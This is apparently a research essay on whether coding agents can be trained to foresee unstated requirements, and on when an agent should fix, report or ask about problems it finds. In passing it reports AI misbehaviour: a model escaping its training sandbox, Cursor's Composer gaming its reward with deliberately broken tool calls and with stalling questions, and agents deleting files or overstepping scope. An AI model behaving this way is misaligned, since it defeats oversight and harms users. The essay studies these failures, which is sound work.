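Cognition has evaluated its models on FrontierCode 1.1, a benchmark that measures more than whether code passes tests. The company trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Apart from the cost penalty, each attempt earned 1 for success or 0 for failure. Cognition reports a score of 50.0% for SWE-2 and 44.2% for Kimi K3. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) had reported a larger rise for the company's previous model, from 30.1% for its base, Kimi K2.7 Code, to 42.3%.

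These results count against the claim that a pass-or-fail reward cannot teach a model to write mergeable code. They leave open whether ordinary functional tests are enough, because a maintainer's entire rubric can also be reduced to a single pass or fail. Cognition repeatedly hardened its graders using earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 (versions saved during training), so success may have required much more than passing a project's original tests. The reward formula doesn't show whether success also depended on criteria for scope or design. But Pan and colleagues write that the company applies its principles of good software engineering in training as well as in FrontierCode, which suggests that its training tasks may reward some of the same qualities.

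General improvement could also explain the gain. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 4.5 points on DeepSWE and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4, similar to its lead on FrontierCode. A model that solves more problems will clear more blockers even if it is no more careful about unstated requirements.

The comparison with Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 started from, is also some evidence against a concern raised by the FrontierCode 2.0 results, that the cost penalty had made SWE-2 less thorough. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and, by Cognition's figures, by 6.2 points on version 2.0. If training had taught SWE-2 to skip the extra searching, its lead would probably have shrunk.

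In late November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported a much bigger improvement. SWE-2.1, trained from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning alone, scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2 and 47.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company used a wider range of tasks, including science, performance engineering and cybersecurity, and controlled the length of attempts better, which let training run longer without becoming unstable. It credits much of the gain in coding to work on general intelligence and long tasks. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, whose predecessor has long and explicit instructions, doubled over the same period. Reinforcement learning could evidently still improve on SWE-2's results, whatever limits models on thoroughness.

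Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes an even steeper rise on the same benchmark, from 3.2% to 24.0%, for a model about a tenth of SWE-2's size. The smaller model's training included an extra stage before reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Cognition built both the models and the benchmark, so it knows better than anyone what FrontierCode rewards. To separate the effect of a better reward from that of better general training, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with functional tests and once with the hardened graders, then have outside maintainers review the code.

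### Keeping graders up to date

A grader that works on today's models may not work on the next ones. The eight models that Cognition compared scored within 11 points of each other on FrontierCode 1.1 but were spread over 28 points on version 2.0, which came out less than five months after the benchmark's launch. SWE-bench Verified had become outdated earlier, and OpenAI stopped using it.

The Qwen team expects the same to happen to graders used in training. A grader tuned on weak programs may not be able to tell good programs from better ones. The team also points out that a fix for the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass the tests, and that the difference matters more once models pass the tests regularly. It proposes improving the grader alongside the model, as it did with the monitor's list of tricks.

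Updating a grader this way is easier for cheating than for omissions. When Cognition trained SWE-2.1, an alarm alerted researchers if the model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran code. Despite extensive checks beforehand, the model found new ways out four times during training, and the researchers could respond each time. Opening a forbidden page or breaking out of a sandbox leaves a trace that a reviewer can find and add to a list. But if an agent never thinks of the receipt page, the record shows no sign of the omission, so whoever updates the grader has to think of receipts unprompted.

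## Can models learn foresight from reviewers, users and later outcomes?

A customer who complains about the wrong date on a receipt reveals a missing requirement without having had to anticipate it. A reviewer's comment or a repair months later can also reveal one. Several teams have trained models on such signals, mostly with gains on ordinary benchmarks, but almost no one has measured whether the models overlook fewer requirements.

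### Verdicts in users' replies

*The Verification Horizon* reports the most detailed experiment. The Qwen team collected conversations between senior engineers at its own company and the coding assistant they used every day. The engineers gave no scores, so the team inferred a verdict from each reply. "No, revert it" is an explicit rejection. Rephrasing the same requirement suggests that the assistant misunderstood it, and moving directly to a new request suggests approval.

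The model Qwen-Plus labelled the conversations round by round. It recorded whether the user's reaction was positive, neutral or negative, how certain the label was and what any complaint was about. It had to quote the words that justified each label and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately assessed whether the user was fair, because an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

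This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the complaints and misunderstandings for 21.1%, so at most 22.3% were labelled by the judge as omissions.

The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The simplest imitates every response equally. The second gives approved responses a little more weight and rejected ones a little less. Reducing the weight of rejected responses to 0.8 raised the average score on three SWE-bench collections from 41.8% to 44.4%, but ignoring them completely lowered it to 37.2%. A rejected response may contain many sensible steps and one mistake, so discarding it wastes good examples.

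The third method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected responses. For each response, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

r = log P(response, new model) − log P(response, frozen copy)

Training raises r for approved responses and lowers it for rejected ones, measured against a running average. The model imitates neutral responses. Suppose an engineer answers the invoice fix with "receipts have the same problem". The judge would probably label that round negative, and training would make the whole response less likely, including the correct edit to the invoice page. If the engineer instead never opens a receipt and writes "great, now add our logo", training would make the same response more likely.

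Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and gained 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its largest gain was 13.3 points on Aone-bench, from 14.8% to 28.1%. Only Aone-bench is internal, although the paper's introduction describes all five benchmarks that way. The others are SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow instructions in a repository.

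A company can use an internal benchmark to compare two versions of a model fairly, and its tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, see what the tests cover, or check how closely the tasks resemble the conversations used in training. If Aone-bench reflects the same engineers' work, some of the 13.3 points may come from familiarity with the company's code and habits, which wouldn't help anyone else. The baseline model also learned from the same conversations, so all five results show the value of the labels, not whether users are a better source of rewards than tests.

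In one comparison, the team looked beyond test results by having an agent score attempts at SWE-bench Verified on six kinds of fault, including omission. On solved tasks, Span-KTO improved the six scores by between 0.5% and 6.8%, so any gain on omissions in test-passing patches was small. Those scores were already high, which left little room to improve. The big gains were on unsolved tasks, where efficiency improved by 34.5% and communication by 26.5%.

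### Rewards from live users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle as short as five hours. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks before the next release. In a trial comparing versions on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement in satisfaction.

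Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with a broken tool call, so the model began making broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. From the outside, this would have looked like caution. The number of edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

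Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. A user may notice a wrong receipt in that time but is unlikely to notice a security hole. Kadam cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reward based on their satisfaction would have reinforced the insecure code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

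### Merge decisions and surviving code

Maintainers look for more than most users do, and GitHub holds a record of their decisions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, used such decisions from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared it finished. They could link only 6% of the segments to a merge decision. For 4%, they could also calculate how much of the agent's code survived:

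survival = lines still present in the final merged change ÷ lines the agent wrote in that segment

They then trained a small model, called a critic, to predict these outcomes from the record of the agent's work. Because the outcomes were so scarce, most versions of the critic also learned to predict 24 signs of trouble, such as insufficient testing or a request to undo the work. A larger model had labelled these signs in every segment.

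A critic trained only on benchmark attempts, where tests decide success, did no better than guessing on real work. It scored 0.48 at predicting whether code would be merged and 0.45 at predicting whether it would survive, where 0.5 is chance. The best critics trained on real outcomes scored 0.64 and 0.69. This supports the view that passing tests differs from satisfying people, although benchmark sessions also differ from real ones in other ways.

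Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 3,673 segments in which all the code had survived. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4%, a gain of 19 tasks, while training on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%. Surviving code seems to be better training material than average, but the evidence is again a test score.

Code survival also fails to detect omissions, because the score falls only when somebody removes or rewrites code. Suppose the agent fixes the invoice page, the user points out that the receipts need the same fix, and the agent makes it in a second segment. If nobody changes the code afterwards, both segments score 1, even though the first missed the receipts. Cursor's count of edits that stay in the code base has the same weakness.

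A maintainer who refuses to merge until the receipts work does penalise the omission, but merge decisions depend on much besides the code. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collected about 141,000 pull requests, 86% of which were merged. Of these pull requests, 71% came from projects that merge at least 85% of what they receive, and another 14% came from projects that merge fewer than 30%. A model could predict most of these decisions by recognising which project the pull request belongs to.

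Acceptance also depends on who wrote the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. For security changes written by agents, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that the best predictors of rejection were title length, description length and the size of the change, so a model rewarded for merges might learn to write better titles.

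Reinforcement learning would cancel some of these biases, because it compares several attempts at the same task in the same project. But a maintainer would have to review every attempt, and the historical record usually contains just one.

Pleasing the reviewer can even harm the code base. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for people's pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agents'. The comments may reflect how much work a change still needs. But a model that learns only from merges could learn to avoid discussion, and so not mention in its pull request description that the receipt page has the same fault.

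### Learning from what reviewers write

Reviewers' comments can explain why a pull request was rejected, but 67.9% of the rejected pull requests sampled in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) had no clear feedback about the reason. Automated reviewers could supply more comments, but in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 12 of the 13 tools each had an average of fewer than 60% useful comments.

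Some researchers have used human review comments to train models to review code better. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewards a model for writing comments that either resemble a human reviewer's or lead to the right edit. Models that write code have learned from pull requests more by imitation than through rewards. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* turns two million pull requests into examples of edits, and the resulting model beat an instruction-tuned baseline by 12.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. A model trained by imitation picks up good habits, but it also learns to repeat any mistake that both the original author and the reviewer missed.

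*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that could make direct use of a comment. After the user replies, it recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word had it known the reply in advance:

credit = log P(word, knowing the reply) − log P(word, not knowing it)

Words that become less likely lose credit. If the reply is "receipts have the same problem", the decision to stop searching should lose credit, while the correct invoice edit should keep most of its credit. Span-KTO would instead make the entire response less likely.

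Applying this to maintainers' comments is still a proposal. No one appears to have trained a coding model on review comments and then had other reviewers count the requirements it missed.

### Simulated users who hold something back

Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of attempts, too many for real people to take part in, so researchers have a language model play the user. They tell the model what the user wants and instruct it to reveal only part of that at first.

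*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) bases its simulated users on recorded sessions between real people and coding agents. The model being trained is given the whole simulated conversation and writes the last response. On repository tasks, its reward is the share of failing tests it makes pass, or zero if it breaks a test that used to pass. The simulated user makes the request more realistic, but success is still defined by the tests.

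*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a complete specification and withholds parts of it, so that the assistant learns to ask for them. It then tests the assistants with people, measuring both the quality of the output and the burden of answering. Withholding parts of a specification can train an agent to find out what a user has left unsaid, but it can't supply a requirement that whoever wrote the full specification never considered, because the simulated user doesn't know about it either. Real feedback can reveal such requirements.

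*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer to training foresight directly. In the paper, assistants learn to revise their answers in mathematics, coding and writing by anticipating how the user would respond. An agent that anticipated the customer's next message might well remember the receipts, provided the simulated customers in its training objected to such omissions.

What an agent learns from a simulated user depends on how that user behaves. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulated user treats "Is there anything else?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking this, though a real customer who hadn't noticed the receipts would say no. The researchers had to train the agent with a stricter user.

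Training with simulated users who describe their needs less completely can cause a different problem. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), agents trained this way acted without confirmation. An agent's measured proactivity can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), one trained agent's proactivity score on a software task ranged from about 75 to 89 across user models, while its productivity score stayed between 55 and 58.

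Conversation logs also record what people say but usually not why they say it. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds conversations in which people reported their reasons and reactions, to make its simulated users more realistic. Those reasons might include expectations that users would never put in a request. These projects mostly measure task completion and conversation quality, so we don't yet know whether agents trained this way would look for a second instance of a bug that no user mentions.

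### Rewards from later steps

A later task can expose a poor early decision without anyone having to describe it. Orlanski and colleagues point out that this works only if the agent has to keep building on its own code.

*SWE-CI* has a scoring formula that a trainer could use as a reward. If a₁ to aₙ are the results after each of n rounds of changes, the score is

(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γⁿaₙ) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

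where γ is at least 1. Suppose a hasty design scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in three rounds, and a careful one scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 1, which gives a plain average, the hasty design wins by 0.63 to 0.60. With γ = 2, later rounds count for more and the careful design wins by 0.64 to 0.53. *SWE-CI* uses the formula only to compare models.

Other researchers have trained models on longer tasks. *Marathoner* (2026) used reinforcement learning on 5,000 single tasks and 3,000 chains of smaller tasks, with a bonus for later stages. Chains of five worked best. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) used chains of real pull requests in which each builds on an earlier one, and carried the agent's own changes forward. A judging model compared each patch with the human one, and only close matches became training examples. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 239 examples produced a 47% relative improvement in its score on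 Toolathlon, a benchmark for long tasks with many tools. Neither method specifically penalises an early decision for making later work harder.

*WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds dependencies into the reward. It merges related pull requests into one large task and records which parts depend on which. A part can't get more credit than the parts it depends on. Say a date module passes half its tests, while a monthly report that relies on it passes all of its own. The cap lowers the report's credit from 1 to 0.5, so the average falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The full reward also takes into account tests passed, whether the solution is complete and any damage to existing behaviour. This reward gave better results than a pass-or-fail reward or one that ignored the dependencies.

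This encourages an agent to get the foundations right, but only as far as the tests check them. If the date module passes its own tests but its awkward design makes the report fail, the module still gets full credit. The agent also receives the whole specification at the start and submits a single patch, so it doesn't have to prepare for requests it hasn't seen.

### Assigning blame after three months

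Suppose a project merges the split version of the multi-line warning. Three months later, somebody redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file, and another contributor has to repair the split warnings. The agent's original attempt might have taken 40 steps, including searching for existing warnings, writing the helper, deciding how to handle multi-line messages, running the tests and summarising its work. The trainer has to find the only wrong step, which was the decision about multi-line messages.

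The simplest approach is to penalise the whole attempt when the change later needs a fix. This can work over enough attempts, because the good steps also occur in changes that never need a fix, but it takes a lot of data. In the follow-up study of merged pull requests, 3.68% of agents' merges needed a verified fix within a month. If a careful habit halved a rate of 4%, a trainer would need roughly 1,100 merges with the habit and 1,100 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By contrast, a grader that checks for split warnings can distinguish good attempts from bad ones within a single group of eight.

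Using one result to reward too much work can also disrupt training. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent that fails a task gets another try. *FC-SWE* tested a version that rewarded both tries according to the final result, so a failed first try earned full reward if the second succeeded. The success rate dropped partway through training before it recovered. Identifying what caused a result would be much harder after three months of other people's changes than after repeated attempts at one task.

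A trainer could instead trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. This finds the split warnings, because the repair edits exactly those lines. It fails for the receipt page. The agent never touched that page, so the project's history would lead to whoever wrote it years earlier.

The hindsight calculation from user replies might work better for omissions. The trainer would show the model the later repair and measure which of its earlier steps become less likely, such as ending the search after the invoice page. But hindsight makes unpredictable events look obvious. If receipts broke because a new law changed the required date format, the model would learn to prepare for changes nobody could have foreseen, and probably to write needlessly complicated code. Someone must first decide whether a competent programmer could have anticipated the repair, the same judgement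 a rubric's author makes in advance.

The cleanest method is to repeat the later task from two versions of the project that differ only in the suspect decision. Redirecting the helper takes one edit in the accepted version. In the other version, the same edit misses some lines and a test of the log file fails because of how the agent wrote the warnings. However, a trainer would need a separate rerun for each suspect decision and a later task that a computer can grade.

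Delay also makes later repairs harder to use for training. At Cursor's fastest pace, more than 400 new versions of the model would appear in three months. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on its own recent output, because older output makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. By the time a mistake is repaired, the current model may no longer make it.

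*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that trainers need to wait so long. The study covered 100 three-part episodes from 50 Python repositories and ran each later task twice, once from the developers' version of the project and once from the agent's own. The agent did worse when building on its own changes, but this was because its earlier work had broken tests, not because the code was harder to maintain. An immediate reward for keeping old tests passing should prevent much of that breakage. However, three changes may be too few for an awkward design to make later work noticeably harder.

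## When should an agent fix, flag or ask about a problem it was not asked to handle?

An agent that fixes every problem it notices could turn a request to correct one date into changes to thirty files, which someone has to review and may not want. Maintainers object to unrequested changes as well as to missed bugs, and FrontierCode's rubrics include criteria for both scope and thoroughness.

The agent can fix the problem, report it when it hands over the work, stop and ask, or leave it without comment.

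### One request, two discoveries

Suppose a user reports that invoices show the day and month in the wrong order and asks for a fix. The agent finds the bug in `format_invoice_date()` and sees the same bug just below it, in `format_receipt_date()`. While searching for other code that handles dates, the agent also notices that password-reset links never expire, so anyone with access to an old reset email could take over the account.

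The bug in the receipt function has the same cause and takes two lines to fix, so a reviewer can check both repairs together. Fixing the reset links, however, requires a product decision about how long a link should last. It would also put security code into a pull request about dates, where the right reviewer might never see it.

Reporting takes a sentence in the closing message and leaves the decision with the user, but the receipts stay wrong until somebody acts. Asking makes most sense when the answer affects the work in progress. For example, another company's software may read the receipts and already compensate for the swapped dates, in which case correcting them would break it. An agent can reasonably leave an awkward variable name unmentioned, but silence about either of these faults is hard to defend.

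A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the circumstances. Let p be the chance that the user wants the extra repair and a the minutes it takes to find and undo an unwanted one. Suppose that a fault nobody mentions eventually costs 60 minutes and that answering a question takes 5. Reading a report takes 2 minutes, plus 5 for a second request if the user wants the repair. The expected costs are then

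fix = (1 − p) × a

report = 2 + 5p

ask = 5

leave = 60p

| Discovery | p | a | Fix | Report | Ask | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bug in the receipt function | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 | 54 |
| Same bug, but another company reads the receipts | 0.7 | 40 | 12 | 5.5 | 5 | 42 |
| Reset links that never expire | 0.3 | 40 | 28 | 3.5 | 5 | 18 |

All the figures are invented, but the ranking in the first and last rows would stay the same even if they changed by a fairly large amount. In the middle row, asking is better by half a minute, and only because the user answers at once. If the agent would have to wait an hour, it should finish the invoice fix and report the rest. Reporting works only if somebody reads the report, and a reader may miss the problem with reset links if the agent's closing message also lists twenty minor complaints.

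### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires models to consider the intent behind an instruction, including goals the user has only implied, as well as its wording. But it forbids them from pursuing goals in ways that "aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions".

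A reader could argue either way about whether a request about invoices logically dictates a repair to receipts. For unclear cases, OpenAI tells the model to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When the model is acting as an agent, it should also keep the risk of irreversible harm low. An extra two-line edit in a pull request is easy to reverse, so under these rules the agent could reasonably fix the receipt function and say so. Nothing in the request dictates a new policy on reset links, so the agent should report the problem with those links.

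OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. OpenAI had already written in an earlier article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it expected agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

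Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar in philosophy to the old one. The discussion of letter and spirit is longer, and a model should now check with the user when it sees an opportunity the user might want, which would cover the reset links. A new passage warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own.

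OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody can override it, to the user level, where a user can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. It seems sensible for coding agents, because a user who writes "fix anything you find" has a right to a larger patch.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The receipt function is a hard case because two programmers could both follow the document in good faith and still disagree about whether to change it.

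Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over all its other guidance. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An agent following a rule has to decide whether the request covers the receipt function, while an agent relying on character would consider what a conscientious programmer would do for this user. Relying on character makes the agent depend less on the exact wording of the request, but it also makes its behaviour harder to predict. In this example, either approach could easily lead the agent to repair the receipt function and add a note about the reset links.

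Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can ask a useful question only if it recognises that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gives models versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that leave out information, and measures whether they detect the gap, ask about the right thing and use the answer. The models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. But when they did interact with the user, they obtained important information and performed up to 74% better than agents that worked without interaction.

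These results suggest that agents' weak point is deciding to ask. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026) also uses an incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified, to study whether agents can recognise that an issue lacks crucial context. *ICAE-Bench* itself has agents build whole projects from scratch, so a missing requirement can affect the architecture and public interfaces. In a bug fix, it usually affects only one patch. Asking early is therefore more useful in a new project, because a wrong guess about the architecture takes much longer to undo.

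Ordinary benchmarks can't reward an agent for asking, since nobody is there to answer and the task stays unfinished. To correct for this, *AM-Bench* (2026) compares a full version of each task with six versions in which some information is ambiguous or missing. It records separately whether the agent finished the work, obeyed the constraints and asked for information or permission, because an agent that stops to wait for a necessary answer may have behaved correctly even though the task is incomplete. The full versions are just as important, since they show how often the same agent asks when it already has everything it needs.

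When training rewards a model only for passing tests and includes no simulated user, an attempt that ends with a question earns nothing, while a guess earns full reward if it passes. This probably teaches models to guess. By contrast, Cursor's Composer asked too many questions when asking let it avoid a penalty for bad code.

A wrong guess does more damage when an agent controls running systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of software deployment and operations tasks, each based on real incidents. The instructions vary in how clearly they state the goal, which system they refer to and how far the effects could spread, but the correct safe action stays the same. Five widely used agent configurations, built on OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, crossed boundaries in consistent ways when instructions were vague. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the instructions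 didn't clearly identify the right one. Information about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on their behaviour. This is worrying because, in the calculation above, an agent should be much more cautious when a mistake would do more harm.

Developers can train models to ask better questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an assistant that detects vague requests and writes questions about them. The fine-tuned model produced more relevant and helpful questions than ordinary prompting did, and people strongly preferred it. That preference doesn't show that the resulting code had fewer omissions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users.

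Even a model that asks good questions about vague requests might not ask about receipts, because the invoice request looks complete. An agent has no reason to ask about them until it finds the second function.

### How often do agents do too much?

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, reverted the blocks one at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They applied the same procedure to the developers' own patches.

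On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Most of the extra edits were harmless or welcome. Of these edits, 61% were to tests, 13% to documentation and 21% to code. Outside test files, the models changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers.

When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. Telling an agent to keep its patch as small as possible could therefore leave a project less protected against bugs if the agent responds by writing fewer tests.

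On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, slightly less than the 14% in developers' patches. In behavioural checks, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the tests. The other 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks, which would be very roughly 1% of all blocks. Reviewers often complain about needless guard clauses, which check for a situation that can't occur, but the blocks that change what the program does deserve more of their attention because they can alter behaviour that nobody asked to change.

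But this method can't distinguish unneeded code from useful code that the tests don't cover. If no test covers receipts, the tests still pass without the receipt repair, so a thorough agent's repair would count as unneeded. Goel and colleagues recognise that tests miss some needed behaviour and treat their figure as an upper limit on the real excess. They also tried a stricter standard, under which a block counts as needed if removing it makes the tests fail or changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch does. Agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers by that standard, but it favours developers because it uses their patch as the reference.

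On DeepSWE, where agents add whole features, 58% of the extra edits were code. The share of needed code tended to be lower for models that solved more of the tasks (a correlation of −0.59). Stronger models may overreach more, or they may handle more situations that the tests don't cover. Someone would have to read the extra code to find out which.

Unrequested actions outside the patch are easier to classify. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and looked for side effects such as deleted files, a wiped credential backup or rewritten settings the user had never mentioned. The experiment covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Agents in permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool overreached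 substantially more often than agents in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overreached when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. When they removed only that statement, the rate of overreach rose to 17.1%. Their reported significance level implies 13 cases among about 76 pairs of runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the increase is clear. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every base model that the products shared.

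Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match the wording of the declaration of scope and stop inferring the limits of the task for themselves. The result also fits an explanation less critical of the agents, which is that the declaration contains real information that a human contractor would follow too. The experiment does show that agents infer these limits unreliably when nobody states them, even when a careful person would hardly need to be told.

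Agents can also mistake a question for a request. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) count it as overreach if a developer asks "why is this slow?" and the agent rewrites the function. The developer asked for a diagnosis and hasn't yet decided whether the problem is worth fixing. The rewrite is overreach even if the agent wrote the slow function itself.

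### Changes that need no retraining

Many harnesses instruct agents to make minimal changes. Such instructions reduce needless edits in single functions, according to research cited by Goel and colleagues, but they barely help in whole repositories. They are also wrong for receipts. A more useful instruction would be to fix the same fault wherever the same cause produces it and to report anything else.

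Another remedy is to trim the patch afterwards. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Share of unneeded code it removed | Share of its removals that were unneeded code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its own changes | 35.5% | 65.7% |
| A program reverts each block and runs the tests the agent can see | 67.3% | 46.3% |

The second method finds more unneeded code but makes more mistakes, and 11% of the patches it trimmed no longer solved the task. It could also remove the receipt repair unless the agent had written a test for it, and the scoring would count that removal as correct. Removing debugging leftovers wouldn't help much either, because only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from exploring or debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks as part of the fix itself.

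Users can also write fuller specifications. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the published accounts of four experienced programmers who adopted agents early. All four defined the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. They let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives but made the architectural decisions themselves. The four are successful and unusually skilled, and the study did not measure whether their habits reduced omissions.

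A guideline file in the repository saves users from repeating such instructions. It could state whether a bug fix should include related functions and where agents should report security problems. But agents in FrontierCode still fail many criteria even though they receive the project's guidelines. A badly chosen rule can also do harm. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow existing structure and style, the agents copied more of the security flaws around them.

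A user and an agent can also agree explicitly on scope. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) explores "boundary contracts", which define which parts of a project an agent may edit. If the agent finds that a necessary change is outside the boundary, the contract could forbid the edit, require the agent to request an extension, or let the agent extend the boundary and record why. Forbidding the edit could make the task impossible to complete correctly. The third option seems enough for the receipt function, since a reviewer can read the reason and reject the edit, but a change to the reset links should need approval first.

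A separate reviewing agent may catch what the first one missed, since models can find some faults when asked to look, but it can also encourage overreach. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer raises objections to a main agent's work and a critic challenges the reviewer. One task was to add an option for extra header rows when Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, writes a certain kind of text table. The model solved it alone with a 24-line patch, but with the reviewing agents it wrote 32 lines and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer had raised the question of what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic let the question pass, and the main agent removed an existing setting and added a new reading method.

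*Adversarial Review* treats this as scope creep and as the system's main failure mode on SWE-bench Verified. But the reviewer's question wasn't obviously out of scope, since somebody who writes a table will often want to read it back. The patch may have failed because the agent handled a fair concern badly. A reviewer could reduce the risk by demonstrating a fault before anyone edits the code, which worked for security on SusVibes. For receipts, the reviewer could print one and show that the date is wrong.

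### Are vague requests to blame?

Better requests would prevent some failures, such as those caused by the ambiguous requirements that Yao and colleagues found in DeepSWE. In the studies of authorisation and of interactive agents, agents also behaved better once they had information that only the user could supply. On this view, developers should improve how people specify work before concluding that models lack foresight.

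The view is strongest where the user knows something that even a careful agent can't discover, such as that another company has adapted its software to the swapped dates. It explains much less about why agents miss stated requirements, as they often did in *FEATUREARC*, since a longer document would have given them more to overlook.

It also requires users to list problems they haven't thought of, which is impossible. A user who knew that receipts had the same bug would have mentioned them. To write a complete request, the user would first have to search the code for every function that swaps the day and month, which is most of the work they wanted to delegate.

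Users can, however, state a policy without knowing where it will apply. For example, "Fix the same fault wherever it occurs" covers functions the user has never heard of. But such general instructions help only partly, as the security reminders did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

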